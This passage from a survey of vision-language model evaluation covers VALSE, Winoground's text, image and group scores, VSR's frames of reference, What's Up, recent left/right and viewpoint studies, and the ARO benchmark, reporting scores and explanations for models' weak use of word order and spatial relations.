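$$\text{T-SHAP}=\frac{\sum_{j\in\text{text}}|\phi_j|}{\sum_{j\in\text{text}}|\phi_j|+\sum_{j\in\text{image}}|\phi_j|}$$

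On VALSE's true captions, the text's share averaged 50.7% for CLIP, 41.9% for LXMERT and between 56% and 62% for four versions of ALBEF. Earlier studies had differed on whether vision-language models rely more on text or on images, and these figures suggest that it depends on the model.

The text's share does not indicate how well a model uses either input, and Parcalabescu and Frank found no correlation between this share and accuracy on VALSE. A version of ALBEF trained for image retrieval had a text share of 60.9% and ranked 73.6% of pairs correctly, while a version trained for question answering had a share of 62.4% and was at chance. A balanced share also cannot rule out a language bias. LXMERT's accuracy fell from 69.2% on small numbers to 42.6% on adversarial counting, as one would expect if the model favoured small numbers, but its text share barely moved, from 47.3% to 46.4%. Parcalabescu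 and Frank present this stability as a strength, because they wanted a measure that does not depend on accuracy.

### Later scores, and the newest generative models

In 2023, the best models that Bugliarello and colleagues tested were still no better than ViLBERT 12-in-1. X-VLM averaged 74.5% and BLIP-2 74.0%. BLIP improved only from 67.8% to 68.8% when more web data expanded its training set from 14 million to 129 million images. Training on the positions of objects helped more. With the same four million images, X-VLM, which had this training, scored 72.4%, while ALBEF, which did not, scored 69.1%.

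The choice of measure matters more for generative models. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, tested four with about seven billion parameters each on two tasks. In the first, the model received the caption and the foil together and chose between them. In the second, it received one sentence and answered whether it matched the picture. The first task is even more lenient than ranking two separate match scores, because the model can compare the sentences directly and pick the more plausible one.

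| Model | Average: choosing / judging | Spatial relations: choosing / judging | Roles swapped: choosing / judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 83% / 50% | 84% / 50% | 82% / 50% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 79% / 59% | 73% / 52% | 88% / 62% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 85% / 56% | 79% / 58% | 90% / 54% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 88% / 76% | 84% / 59% | 83% / 67% |

BakLLaVA's 50% comes from answering "no match" to every sentence. mPLUG-Owl3, the newest of the four, had no such extreme bias overall, but on spatial relations it accepted 93% of the captions and rejected only 25% of the foils. When choosing between sentences, most of the models beat GPT-1 and GPT-2 on these two parts. Those are weak baselines, however, because each model contains a much larger language model that may be better at spotting an implausible sentence. Running those language models without the picture would give a fairer baseline.

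Parcalabescu and Frank also extended MM-SHAP to generative models by averaging the contributions over all words in an answer. The text's share was 85% or more for all four models. Part of this must come from the instructions, which count as text and which the model needs in order to answer the question, so the figure is not directly comparable with CLIP's 50.7%.

Other results from the same year also show weak spatial scores. Dogan, Kesen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Linguistic Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs in the Lens of Few-Shot Learning*, asked 14 generative models whether each sentence described the picture. The best, InternVL-Chat-V1.5, averaged 77.4% but scored only 61.3% on spatial relations. Some models did badly because they did not answer "yes" or "no". Idefics-9B scored 45.2% without examples in the prompt, 63.8% with eight similar examples, and 80.6% when those examples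 included step-by-step reasoning. This reasoning lowered the scores of other models, including OpenFlamingo, which often stopped giving a direct answer.

The newest scores, from *FewMMBench* (Dogan, Kesen and colleagues, 2026), cover only part of VALSE. *FewMMBench* selected 250 items each from plurality, actions and coreference and tested 26 openly available models with up to nine billion parameters. With examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 90.8% on plurality and 94.0% on both actions and coreference. These scores are well above those of 2022, but the model again chose between a caption and a foil shown together. The actions score also combines replaced verbs with swapped roles, so it does not show how well the model tracks who does what to whom.

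## Winoground: the same words in a different order

In two parts of VALSE, a language model could often pick the true caption without the picture. Winoground prevents this by asking a model to match two photographs with two captions that contain the same words in a different order. Thrush and colleagues designed it to test whether vision-language models use word order when they relate a sentence to a picture.

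### Descent from the Winograd Schema Challenge

Winoground's design comes from a text-only test of language understanding, which Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012) as an alternative to the Turing test. Each question asks what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. People find such questions easy, and *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) gives a human accuracy of 92.1% on a set of 143 schemas.

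The twin sentences guard against shortcuts because a program that always chooses the first noun gets one of them wrong. Levesque and colleagues warn that a carelessly written pair loses this protection. In their example, women stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or, in the twin, "carcinogenic". Only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic, so a program can answer from word associations alone.

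Winoground keeps the twin format, but its questions are about photographs instead of pronouns. Its twins also use the same words in a different order instead of differing by one word, which removes the clue in the pregnancy example.

### The 400 items

Four expert annotators wrote the captions and searched Getty Images, a commercial photo library, for matching pictures. Each item has two pictures and two captions. An item qualified if its captions had the same words or word parts in a different order, and if the annotator preferred both correct pairings of picture and caption to both wrong ones. The 400 items give 1,600 pairings, 800 of them correct.

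The annotators also tagged each item by what changes places:

| Swap | One caption | The other caption | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | there is a mug in some grass | there is some grass in a mug | 141 |
| Relation | a person sits and a dog stands | a person stands and a dog sits | 233 |
| Both | it's a fire truck | it's a truck fire | 26 |

An object swap exchanges noun phrases, while a relation swap exchanges verbs, adjectives, prepositions or adverbs, so the relation tag covers more than relations in the everyday sense. For example, "painting the white wall red" counts as a relation swap, although it tests which colour belongs to the wall and which to the paint. The "both" tag covers captions with two separate swaps and captions in which a word changes part of speech, as "fire" and "truck" do.

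Thrush and colleagues avoided gendered words, so Winoground has no captions like VALSE's "A man shouts at a woman". Its captions distinguish people by other properties, such as height in "the taller person hugs the shorter person". To match that caption to the right image, a model must recognize whether the taller or the shorter person is doing the hugging.

Three further tags describe the pictures. "Series" items use two photographs from the same photo series, usually with the same people, background and lighting. "Symbolic" items require the model to interpret something like a child's drawing. "Pragmatics" items involve idioms, or captions that fit one picture only slightly better than the other. Not every item tests only composition. In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) later found 171 items with none of the extra difficulties or peculiarities they looked for.

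### Why a model that ignores word order fails

A model that ignores word order gives both captions the same score for any picture. Winoground counts a tie as a failure, so the model never picks the right caption. It also cannot pick the right picture for both captions, because whichever picture scores higher for one caption also scores higher for the other. The model therefore gets zero on all of Winoground's measures, well below chance.

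A text-only baseline also gets zero, because it favours the same caption for both pictures. A model that looks only at the pictures gets zero too, since it favours the same picture for both captions.

A few items move parts of words instead of whole words. For instance, "watching the present" becomes "presenting the watch". A model could tell these captions apart without using word order, since only one contains "watching".

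### The text, image and group scores

Let s(C, I) be the match score of a caption and a picture, where C₁ belongs with I₁ and C₂ with I₂. An item passes the text test (the right caption for each picture) or the image test (the right picture for each caption) when

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Text:}\quad & s(C_1,I_1)>s(C_2,I_1)\ \text{ and }\ s(C_2,I_2)>s(C_1,I_2)\\
\text{Image:}\quad & s(C_1,I_1)>s(C_1,I_2)\ \text{ and }\ s(C_2,I_2)>s(C_2,I_1)
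\end{aligned}
$$

The group score requires an item to pass both tests. Each score is the percentage of items that pass. Diwan and colleagues swap the definitions of the text and image scores, but the numbers in their results table follow the original naming.

Thrush and colleagues scored twins together because Yanai Elazar and colleagues had found that scoring each twin separately on the Winograd Schema Challenge makes models look better than they are.

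A model that assigns its four scores at random passes the text test 25% of the time, which is the chance level. The test consists of two comparisons with no score in common, so each succeeds half the time independently of the other. The same holds for the image test. Chance on the group test is 16.67%, because 4 of the 24 possible orders of the scores put both correct pairings above both wrong ones.

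The chance of passing both tests by luck is 1/6, which is higher than 25% × 25% because the two tests use the same four numbers. An item that passes the text test by luck will also pass the image test two times in three. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, prove that the chance for k pictures and k captions is (k−1)!/(2k−1)!, which gives 1/6 for two and 1/60 for three.

An example shows how the scores can come apart:

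| | First picture | Second picture |
|---|---|---|
| First caption | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Second caption | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The right caption scores higher than the wrong one for both the first picture (0.31 to 0.30) and the second (0.35 to 0.34), so the item passes the text test. The second caption also scores higher with its own picture (0.35) than with the first (0.30). But the first caption scores higher with the second picture (0.34) than with its own (0.31), so the item fails the image test and therefore the group test.

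### Results in 2022

Thrush and colleagues tested 19 versions of 12 models. To measure human performance, they used crowd workers who had passed a ten-question qualifying test. The workers saw one picture with one caption and answered whether the caption matched. At least ten people judged each of the 1,600 pairings, and the human match score was the share who answered "yes". The table gives the main results and the number of images used in each model's image–text training.

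| | Type | Training images (millions) | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | | | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| Chance | | | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| VinVL | Cross-encoder | 1.9 | 37.8% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| FLAVA, matching score | Cross-encoder | 70 | 32.3% | 20.5% | 14.3% |
| ViLLA (large) | Cross-encoder | 4.2 | 37.0% | 13.3% | 11.0% |
| UNITER (large) | Cross-encoder | 4.2 | 38.0% | 14.0% | 10.5% |
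| ViLT | Cross-encoder | 4.1 | 34.8% | 14.0% | 9.3% |
| FLAVA, contrastive score | Dual encoder | 70 | 25.3% | 13.5% | 9.0% |
| CLIP | Dual encoder | 400 | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| ViLBERT | Cross-encoder | 3.3 | 23.8% | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| LXMERT | Cross-encoder | 0.2 | 19.3% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| VisualBERT | Cross-encoder | 0.3 | 15.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% |

Several models beat chance on the text score, but none did on the image or group score. The best group score, VinVL's 14.5%, was 71 points below the crowd workers' score. Thrush and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by splitting the items into four equal parts. By this estimate, CLIP's group score is between about 5% and 11%, clearly below chance. VinVL's range, from about 7% to 22%, includes the chance level.

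A model can also pass an item by a margin too small to mean much. Only the large version of ViLLA correctly matched "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" to their pictures, and the deciding margin was 0.00013.

FLAVA allows the cleanest comparison between the two designs because the same model produces both kinds of score. Its joint matching score did better than its contrastive score on all three measures, by five to seven points. Processing picture and text jointly may therefore help, but it did not lift the image or group score above chance, so a dual encoder's compression of each input into one vector cannot be the only cause of failure.

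These scores are from 2022 models. Zhu and colleagues later measured a group score of 69.75% for GPT-4.1, while the best dual encoder they tested reached 13.00%.

### How a score can fall below chance

A model can score below chance without any tendency to choose the wrong answer, simply by favouring one picture in each pair whatever the caption. In the worked example, the second picture scores higher with both captions. If that happens on every item, one of the two captions is always matched to the wrong picture, so the image score and the group score are both zero. The text score can still be high, because it compares the two captions for each picture separately.

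Anudeep and Poddar (2026), in *Where Compositionality Hides*, put this into a formula. Let the margin m be the average score of the two correct pairings minus the average score of the two wrong ones. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average scores of the first and second picture over both captions. An item passes the image test only when

$$m>|a_1-a_2|$$

In the worked example, the correct pairings average 0.33 and the wrong ones 0.32, a margin of 0.01. The first picture averages 0.305 across the two captions and the second averages 0.345, a lead of 0.04. The margin is too small to offset this lead, so the second picture scores higher with both captions.

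When Anudeep and Poddar ran CLIP on Winoground, it failed the image test on 355 of the 400 items. In 213 of those (60%), the margin was positive but smaller than one picture's overall lead over the other. A low image score therefore partly reflects how unevenly a model scores the two pictures overall. The 213 items can't be counted as successes, though, because a model with random scores would have a positive margin in half of all items.

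The text test works the same way, except that the lead belongs to a caption instead of a picture. Two captions made of the same words are likely to have similar vectors, whereas two photographs can differ in lighting, framing and background, so one picture's lead will tend to be larger than one caption's. This may be why all 19 versions had a higher text score than image score. Thrush and colleagues did not settle on an explanation for the gap, but suggested that text encoders might be stronger or that text might carry different biases.

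### Results by tag

The next table gives text, image and group scores by tag. A caption such as "water is in a bottle" has one main predicate, and "left is blue and right is red" has two. For the three picture tags, Thrush and colleagues list 41 symbolic, 31 series and 24 pragmatics items, but their percentages match only the smaller counts in the table.

| Tag | Items | Crowd workers | VinVL | CLIP |
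|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 141 | 92 / 91 / 89% | 37 / 18 / 14% | 35 / 8 / 6% |
| Relation | 233 | 89 / 91 / 87% | 38 / 18 / 14% | 23 / 9 / 6% |
| Both | 26 | 77 / 58 / 58% | 42 / 19 / 19% | 81 / 42 / 38% |
| One main predicate | 292 | 87 / 86 / 83% | 39 / 21 / 17% | 35 / 13 / 10% |
| Two main predicates | 108 | 95 / 96 / 94% | 33 / 8 / 6% | 19 / 4 / 2% |
| Symbolic | 28 | 96 / 93 / 93% | 25 / 18 / 14% | 39 / 4 / 4% |
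| Series | 23 | 96 / 91 / 91% | 35 / 17 / 13% | 9 / 0 / 0% |
| Pragmatics | 17 | 59 / 41 / 41% | 29 / 6 / 6% | 35 / 6 / 6% |

CLIP did far better on the 26 "both" items than on the rest, and its text score on them was slightly higher than that of the crowd workers. These items include some of the shortest and least compositional captions. For example, a model may have learned "a fire truck" and "a truck on fire" as whole units that name different things. Of the 32 items that CLIP passed on the group score, 10 were "both" items. Without the "both" items, its group score falls from 8.0% to 5.9%.

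On the 23 series items, 12 of the 19 versions had a group score of zero, six passed one item, and VinVL passed three. Thrush and colleagues conclude that most models always chose the same picture, or the same caption, regardless of the other input. A single zero is weak evidence on so few items, because a model that passes 8% of items in general would pass none of these about 15% of the time. The text scores are stronger evidence. UNITER's fell from 38.0% over the whole test to 4.3% (one item) on the series items, a drop that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

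Human scores on the pragmatics items are low largely because workers judged each pairing of picture and caption separately, with a yes or no. The caption "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" fits both a child looking through the glass and a child who has it at their side. All ten workers accepted it for both pictures, so the pictures tied at 100%, and a tie fails the image test. Thrush and colleagues expect that human scores would be substantially higher if people saw both pictures and both captions at once, or if many more people judged each pairing. Diwan and colleagues add that even a perfect respondent could fail some items under the yes-or-no question. The 85.5% is therefore a conservative estimate of human ability.

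### The explanations Thrush and colleagues offered

Weak visual encoders may explain some of these failures. If a model represents two photographs almost identically, it will favour the same caption for both and fail the text test. The series items fit this explanation, since their photographs are similar and the text scores of UNITER and CLIP fell sharply on them. VinVL, whose object detector was trained on a larger dataset, kept nearly its usual text score.

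Thrush and colleagues also suggest that the models above chance on text had richer features. For example, ViLT, FLAVA and CLIP encode the whole picture, not only regions found by a detector. But UNITER, ViLLA, LXMERT and ViLBERT all take their image features from the same type of detector, trained on the same dataset, and UNITER's text score was twice LXMERT's. Image features therefore cannot explain all the differences in score.

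A visualisation of ViLT suggests a binding problem instead. Thrush and colleagues mapped which parts of the picture the model linked to each word in the captions "a brown dog is on a white couch" and "a white dog is on a brown couch". The model linked the brown dog to "white dog" as strongly as to "brown dog", as if it ignored the adjective. This is one example, not a measurement over the whole test.

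The better models tended to score lower on longer captions. The correlation between caption length and group score was −0.22 for CLIP and −0.20 for VinVL, compared with +0.20 for people. Thrush and colleagues take this as a possible sign of weak language encoding, but a correlation of −0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in scores. The shortest captions are also the least compositional, so length may be a proxy for how much the meaning depends on word order.

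Winoground also tested whether models give higher match scores to captions that are more probable under GPT-2. The models' correlations were close to zero, between −0.07 and +0.01, so their scores on these captions depended little on how natural the wording was.

The models may score poorly because they were trained on too little data. The number of training images correlated strongly with the text score (0.84), the image score (0.76) and the group score (0.75). These correlations exclude CLIP and FLAVA as outliers, although these two models had by far the most data. CLIP had about 95 times as many training images as UNITER but scored lower on all three measures. VinVL had the best group score despite having fewer than half as many images as UNITER. VSE++ and VSRN were among the models with the least data and also use an older type of network, so the correlations may partly reflect differences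 in design.

VSE++ and VSRN are trained with a focus on the hardest negative, the wrong image-caption pairing that the model currently scores highest. Thrush and colleagues expected this to help on Winoground, but the models' group scores were between 2.8% and 4.5%. This result does not rule out the method, because the models had learned from at most 110,000 images, and the wrong pairings came from ordinary photo captions, which seldom include both a sentence and its reordering.

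## VSR: true or false statements about where things are

Unlike Winoground, Visual Spatial Reasoning (VSR) gives a model only one picture and one statement, such as "The cat is behind the laptop", to judge as true or false. Liu and colleagues built it because earlier datasets of real photographs mixed spatial relations with other difficulties. Synthetic datasets avoided that problem but had few relations, and often used objects such as spheres, which have no front or back. VSR covers 66 relations and, unlike VALSE, comes with training data.

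### How annotators wrote the statements

Liu and colleagues drew two types of object at random, such as a cat and a laptop, and collected the COCO pictures that contain exactly one of each, leaving out those in which either object was very small. An annotator then saw two of these pictures and completed the sentence "The cat is ___ the laptop" with a relation from a list of 71. The sentence had to be true of one picture and false of the other, so it produced one true and one false item.

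This method discourages trivial relations such as "near", which often fit both pictures. It also limits the text shortcut that affected VALSE, because the same sentence appears once as true and once as false, as long as both items pass the later check.

For that check, at least three other people judged each item without seeing its label. Liu and colleagues kept an item if at least two-thirds of them agreed with the label, which left 10,972 of 12,809 items. They also looked at 100 items on which people disagreed. About 30 contained annotation errors, and the rest were ambiguous.

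The dataset has two splits. The random split assigns 70% of the items to training, 10% to development and 20% to testing. The zero-shot split uses separate groups of objects for training and testing, so if "dog" appears in the training items, it appears in none of the test items. This split has only 5,560 items, 616 of them for testing, because it leaves out every statement that combines objects from different groups.

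### Frames of reference

Words such as "left" and "behind" need a frame of reference, a system of coordinates for placing one object relative to another. A relative frame uses a viewer's position. An intrinsic frame uses the reference object's own front, back and sides, so "behind the chair" means on the side with the backrest.

One VSR picture shows a potted plant beside a bench. The plant is to the left of the bench from the viewer's point of view, but to the right from the bench's own point of view. VSR counts a statement as true if it holds from either point of view and false only if it fails from both. "The potted plant is at the right side of the bench" and "The potted plant is at the left side of the bench" are therefore both true.

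Liu and colleagues argue that the task is still well defined, because a model that can identify both frames could answer every item correctly. For the plant, the model would have to locate both objects, recognise which way the bench faces, and label the statement true if it holds in either frame. Models trained on VSR can learn this rule from the labels, but a model tested without that training has no labels to learn it from. If it labels the statement about the right side false, its answer is normal from the viewer's position but counts as an error in VSR.

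To find out how often this matters, Liu and colleagues labelled the frames of 616 true left/right statements and found that 84% were true only in the relative frame, 11% only in the intrinsic frame, and 5% in both. A model that always used the viewer's frame, and made no other mistakes, would wrongly reject that 11% but get every false statement right, since those are false in both frames. If half of all left/right statements are true, its accuracy would be about 94%. An otherwise perfect model that always used the object's frame would score only about 58%. The rule can therefore lower a competent viewer-centred model's accuracy by a few points, but it cannot explain a score near chance.

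The choice of frame also depends on what the statement describes. The intrinsic frame alone fits 16% of the true left/right statements that mention a person and 9% of the others. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *AlloEgo-VLM* that everyday descriptions often don't state the frame, and that existing models then answer inconsistently. They attribute the inconsistency to too little training on frames and object orientations.

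### Results in 2022

Liu and colleagues trained three cross-encoders on VSR. They tested CLIP without training it on VSR, by ranking each statement against its opposite or negation. The human figure is the average of two people on 500 items from the random split.

| | Random split | Unseen objects |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95.4% | not measured |
| LXMERT | 70.1% | 61.2% |
| ViLT | 69.3% | 63.0% |
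| CLIP, no training on VSR | 56.0% | 54.5% |
| VisualBERT | 55.2% | 51.0% |
| Chance | 50% | 50% |

VisualBERT has no explicit information about where anything is in an image, which probably explains its low score. LXMERT, by contrast, receives the coordinates of each image region, and ViLT marks the position of each image patch.

Relations that depend on which way an object faces were the hardest. On the random split, the models averaged close to chance on the orientation group, which includes "facing", "facing away from" and "parallel to". Accuracy on a relation did not correlate with its number of training examples, so Liu and colleagues conclude that some relations are inherently hard for these models. But many relations have few test items, so the analysis could have missed a weak correlation.

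Statements about left and right were also difficult. ViLT scored 54.2% on them, far below what a model could get by always using the viewer's frame of reference, so confusion about frames cannot be the main cause of its errors. Its accuracy rose to 59.2% when it was trained to predict the frame first, although it still predicted the frame poorly.

On unseen objects, ViLT's margin over chance shrank by about a third and LXMERT's by 44%. The smaller training set is unlikely to be the main reason, because accuracy on this split had mostly levelled off with three-quarters of the training data. The models had therefore learned some things that were specific to particular objects, such as which relations usually hold between a person and an oven.

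Some of that knowledge is legitimate. Accuracy on relations of closeness, such as "near" and "far from", fell from almost 75% to chance. Liu and colleagues explain that what counts as near depends on the object, since a person near an oven is usually much closer to it than a person near a train. The drop therefore reflects both learned co-occurrence and missing knowledge about the new objects. Overall, the models kept more than half of their lead over chance, so memorised object pairs do not explain all of their performance.

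### What's Up: the same two objects in different positions

Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, avoided the bias of everyday photographs towards usual arrangements, such as mugs on tables, by taking their own. They placed the same two objects in four different arrangements and used a tripod to keep the rest of the scene nearly constant. The benchmark, What's Up, has 820 photographs in two subsets:

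- **Subset A** shows an object on, under, to the left of or to the right of a table or chair.
- **Subset B** shows two objects of similar size on a tabletop, with one in front of, behind, to the left of or to the right of the other.

The model chooses among four captions that differ only in the preposition. Left and right always follow the viewer's perspective, which avoids the problem of VSR's two frames of reference. A model that always chooses "on" for subset A gets 25%, which is chance. It scores zero on two stricter measures, pair accuracy, which requires correct answers for two opposite arrangements, such as "on" and "under", and set accuracy, which requires all four.

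Kamath and colleagues tested 18 models. The best, a version of BLIP trained for visual question answering, scored 47.8%, while two versions of CLIP scored 31.0% and 26.1%. Human experts found the correct caption the obvious choice for all 100 items they checked. Some models chose the same one or two prepositions for every photograph.

To find out why, Kamath and colleagues examined LAION-2B, a collection of web images and captions used to train open versions of CLIP. Common spatial prepositions appear in only about 0.2% of its captions, and many of those captions are ambiguous or easy to guess without the picture. "Left" may refer to the viewer's left or that of a person in the picture, and "in front of" may mean closer to the camera or ahead of someone who is facing sideways. A caption about a house above water is easy to guess. Models can also usually ignore prepositions during contrastive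 training, for the same reason that they can usually ignore word order.

The word "background" is more common, appearing in 0.84% of captions. When Kamath and colleagues asked two CLIP models which object was "behind" the other, accuracy averaged 52%, with chance at 50%. Rephrasing the captions to put one object "in the background" raised accuracy to 67%. The models had therefore learned something about depth that testing with the word "behind" did not reveal.

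Training on more examples of prepositions did not solve the problem. Further training on four million LAION captions with spatial prepositions raised CLIP's What's Up score from 31.0% to 33.1%. Training on spatial captions for COCO and a similar photo collection improved accuracy on new pictures from those collections by an average of 14.6 points but lowered the What's Up score by 4.3 points. As with VSR's unseen objects, much of the improvement did not carry over to unfamiliar scenes.

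### Left and right in current models

The best recent generative models have almost solved What's Up. *Readout Blindness* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared dual encoders with generative models that answered in text. It used only the left/right statements from VSR and gave each photograph in subset B of What's Up two possible answers instead of four.

| Model | VSR, left/right | What's Up A | What's Up B |
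|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| CLIP | 53.9% | 27.0% | 53.7% |
| SigLIP2 | 54.7% | 29.2% | 51.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 63.7% | 44.0% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 88.0% | 99.4% | 100% |

Qwen3.6's 88.0% accuracy on the VSR statements depends on the pictures. It fell to 49.7% when Li and colleagues replaced each picture with an unrelated one. The either-frame rule may account for some of the errors Qwen3.6 made with the original pictures, but probably no more than half, since a perfect viewer-centred model would score about 94%. The 88.0% also excludes "facing", "parallel to" and the other orientation relations that were hardest in 2022.

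Scores vary widely among smaller models. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports What's Up scores from 44% for Pixtral-12B to 88% for Qwen3-VL-8B, so more parameters do not guarantee a higher score. In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026), a base model reached 95.6% when it answered yes or no to each relation separately.

Flipping a picture horizontally should reverse the answer to a left/right question, so it can test whether a model uses the picture. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on CV-Bench, a benchmark of questions about photographs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 90.1% of the original left/right questions correctly and gave the same answer after the flip on only 8.6%. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 73.1% correctly and repeated its answer on 46.0%, mostly because it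 tends to answer "left".

Cui and colleagues then left the pixels unchanged and mirrored only the encoding that gives the image encoder each patch's position. In five models, this produced the same answer as flipping the picture on 84% to 93% of questions. Other changes to the encoding also reversed many answers, so part of the effect comes simply from disrupting it. Random rearrangements reversed more answers when they swapped the order of the two objects than when they kept it, which suggests the models use the objects' positions to tell left from right.

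### Orientation, viewpoint and depth

Broader spatial tests are still difficult for the newest models. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on questions about relations, viewpoints and the order of events in images and video. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest at 71.6%, followed by Astra at 69.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.5%. These averages combine several skills, so narrower tests are needed to show which relations cause the errors.

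Vision-language models can misread even the direction of a simple symbol. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested commercial models on eye charts whose symbols all pointed the same way. Every model read 88% to 100% of the right-pointing symbols correctly. In fast mode, GPT read 96.6% of the upward-pointing symbols correctly, while Claude and Gemini read none. With more time to reason, Claude reached 35.1% and Gemini 6.8%. Claude read downward-pointing symbols perfectly in fast mode, so its failure was specific to one direction.

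Vision-language models find it harder to take another viewpoint than to tell left from right in the picture. *OrientSAM* (Fan, Yin and Li, 2026) examined questions that ask for a spatial relation from the viewpoint of a person or object in the scene. Eight models averaged 63.8% accuracy when the camera's view gave the same answer and 39.9% when it gave a different one. They chose the camera's answer 60.1% of the time when it was wrong, almost as often as when it was right, so on average the other viewpoint had little effect on their answers. GPT-4o did better, choosing the camera's answer 80.3% of the time when it was right and 53.8% when it was wrong. The eight models did not include the newest frontier systems.

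*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a stronger version of this bias in a test where models must say how a string of characters looks to a monkey in the picture. Across 103 models, average accuracy was 9.0%, and the best model reached 33.9%. About 76% of the answers gave the string as it appears from the camera's viewpoint. Answering from that viewpoint would also produce errors on VSR statements that are true only in the intrinsic frame.

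Depth causes errors even when the viewpoint is clear. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) uses computer-generated scenes in which the flat picture suggests the right answer for half of the statements and the wrong answer for the other half. In one scene, a cube looks wider than the gap between two other objects, but only because it is closer to the camera. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that the cube would not fit through the gap. Given a top-down map of the same scene, all three answered that it would.

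On the whole benchmark, these models scored 76% to 86% at low reasoning effort, but their accuracy was 18 to 37 points lower when the flat picture was misleading. Some of that gap comes from occlusion and borderline cases, which affect the relations "touching" and "between". Without those two relations, the gap was 7 to 29 points. The bias also appeared in photographs from CV-Bench. The lower of two objects in a picture is usually closer, and the models were 10 to 22 points less accurate when the lower object was farther away.

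Relying on the flat picture is often reasonable, because it gave the right answer for 82% to 99% of statements about four of the relations when Dan placed the objects at random. Given the objects' ground coordinates and a definition of each relation, the same three models answered 99% to 100% of the statements correctly, so the errors do not come from an inability to reason about space. *When More Is Less* (2026) reports a similar but smaller effect with photographs. Adding written information about the objects' positions, sizes or orientations improved accuracy on VSR and another spatial benchmark by up to 9.6%, while instructions to reason about space lowered VSR accuracy by up to 2.0%.

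## Wrong captions written by rule, and models trained on them

Winoground has only 400 items because experts wrote every caption and searched for every picture. A program can make wrong captions much faster by swapping or replacing words in true ones. From 2022, researchers used this method to build far larger tests and to train models to do better on them.

### ARO: swapped relations, swapped attributes and scrambled sentences

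*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order) benchmark. It has over 50,000 items, enough to score many relations separately. Two of its four tests draw on Visual Genome, a collection of over 100,000 images with labels for objects, attributes and relations.

In the relation test (23,937 items), the model chooses between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating ...". In the attribute test (28,748 items), the foil swaps two objects' properties, so the foil for "the crouched cat and the open door" describes an open cat and a crouched door. A program filled in the sentences from the labels, cropped each picture to the two objects, and left out symmetric relations such as "near".

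The other two tests, COCO Order and Flickr30k Order, pair each human-written caption with four scrambled versions. For example, one version shuffles the nouns and adjectives, and another shuffles the words within each group of three. With five captions to choose from, chance accuracy is 20%.

| | Relation | Attribute | COCO Order | Flickr30k Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
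| CLIP | 59% | 62% | 46% | 59% |
| BLIP | 59% | 88% | 32% | 37% |
| X-VLM | 73% | 87% | 36% | 47% |
| FLAVA | 24% | 73% | 4% | 13% |

FLAVA scores far below chance on relations and word order, so it responds to word order but tends to prefer the wrong order. CLIP picks the original COCO caption more than twice as often as it would by chance, so it is also at least partly sensitive to word order.

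The relation scores weight every relation equally, even though about two-thirds of the items (15,482) use "to the left of" or "to the right of". Every model scored between 49% and 52% on these items. If every item counted equally, CLIP's relation score would fall from 59% to about 51%, by a rough calculation. The left/right items are also the hardest to guess from wording alone, since a chair is as likely to be left of a table as right of it.

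### Why a model can do well without word order

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested how much retrieval depends on word order by shuffling all the words in each COCO caption and repeating the standard test. In a separate run, they cut each picture into nine patches and shuffled those. The table shows how often a model ranked a correct caption first among thousands for a picture.

| | Intact | Words shuffled | Picture shuffled |
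|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 81.4% | 69.0% | 59.4% |
| X-VLM | 79.1% | 63.3% | 46.3% |
| CLIP | 50.3% | 34.1% | 28.4% |
| FLAVA | 45.4% | 33.8% | 18.2% |

CLIP lost about a third of its accuracy when the words were in random order. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe most of these losses as marginal, but that understates CLIP's. Some of the loss may come from how different shuffled captions are from the normal ones used in training. All four models still found a correct caption far more often than chance, so most of the information they need for this task is in the words themselves rather than their order.

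Their explanation for the failures on ARO starts with the contrastive loss, which rewards a model for scoring each picture's own caption above the others in the batch.

1. The other captions are a random selection, so they usually mention different things. A picture of a horse eating grass might compete with captions about a kitchen, a train and a birthday cake.
2. A model that detects only a horse and some grass can already give the right caption nearly all the weight, which brings the loss for that picture close to zero.
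3. Ignoring word order costs something only if the batch also contains "the grass is eating the horse". The model then gives both captions the same score, so the right one gets at most half the weight, and the loss for that picture is at least log 2, or about 0.69.
4. Such reversals are rare. If one picture in 10,000 met one, ignoring word order would add only about 0.00007 to the average loss.

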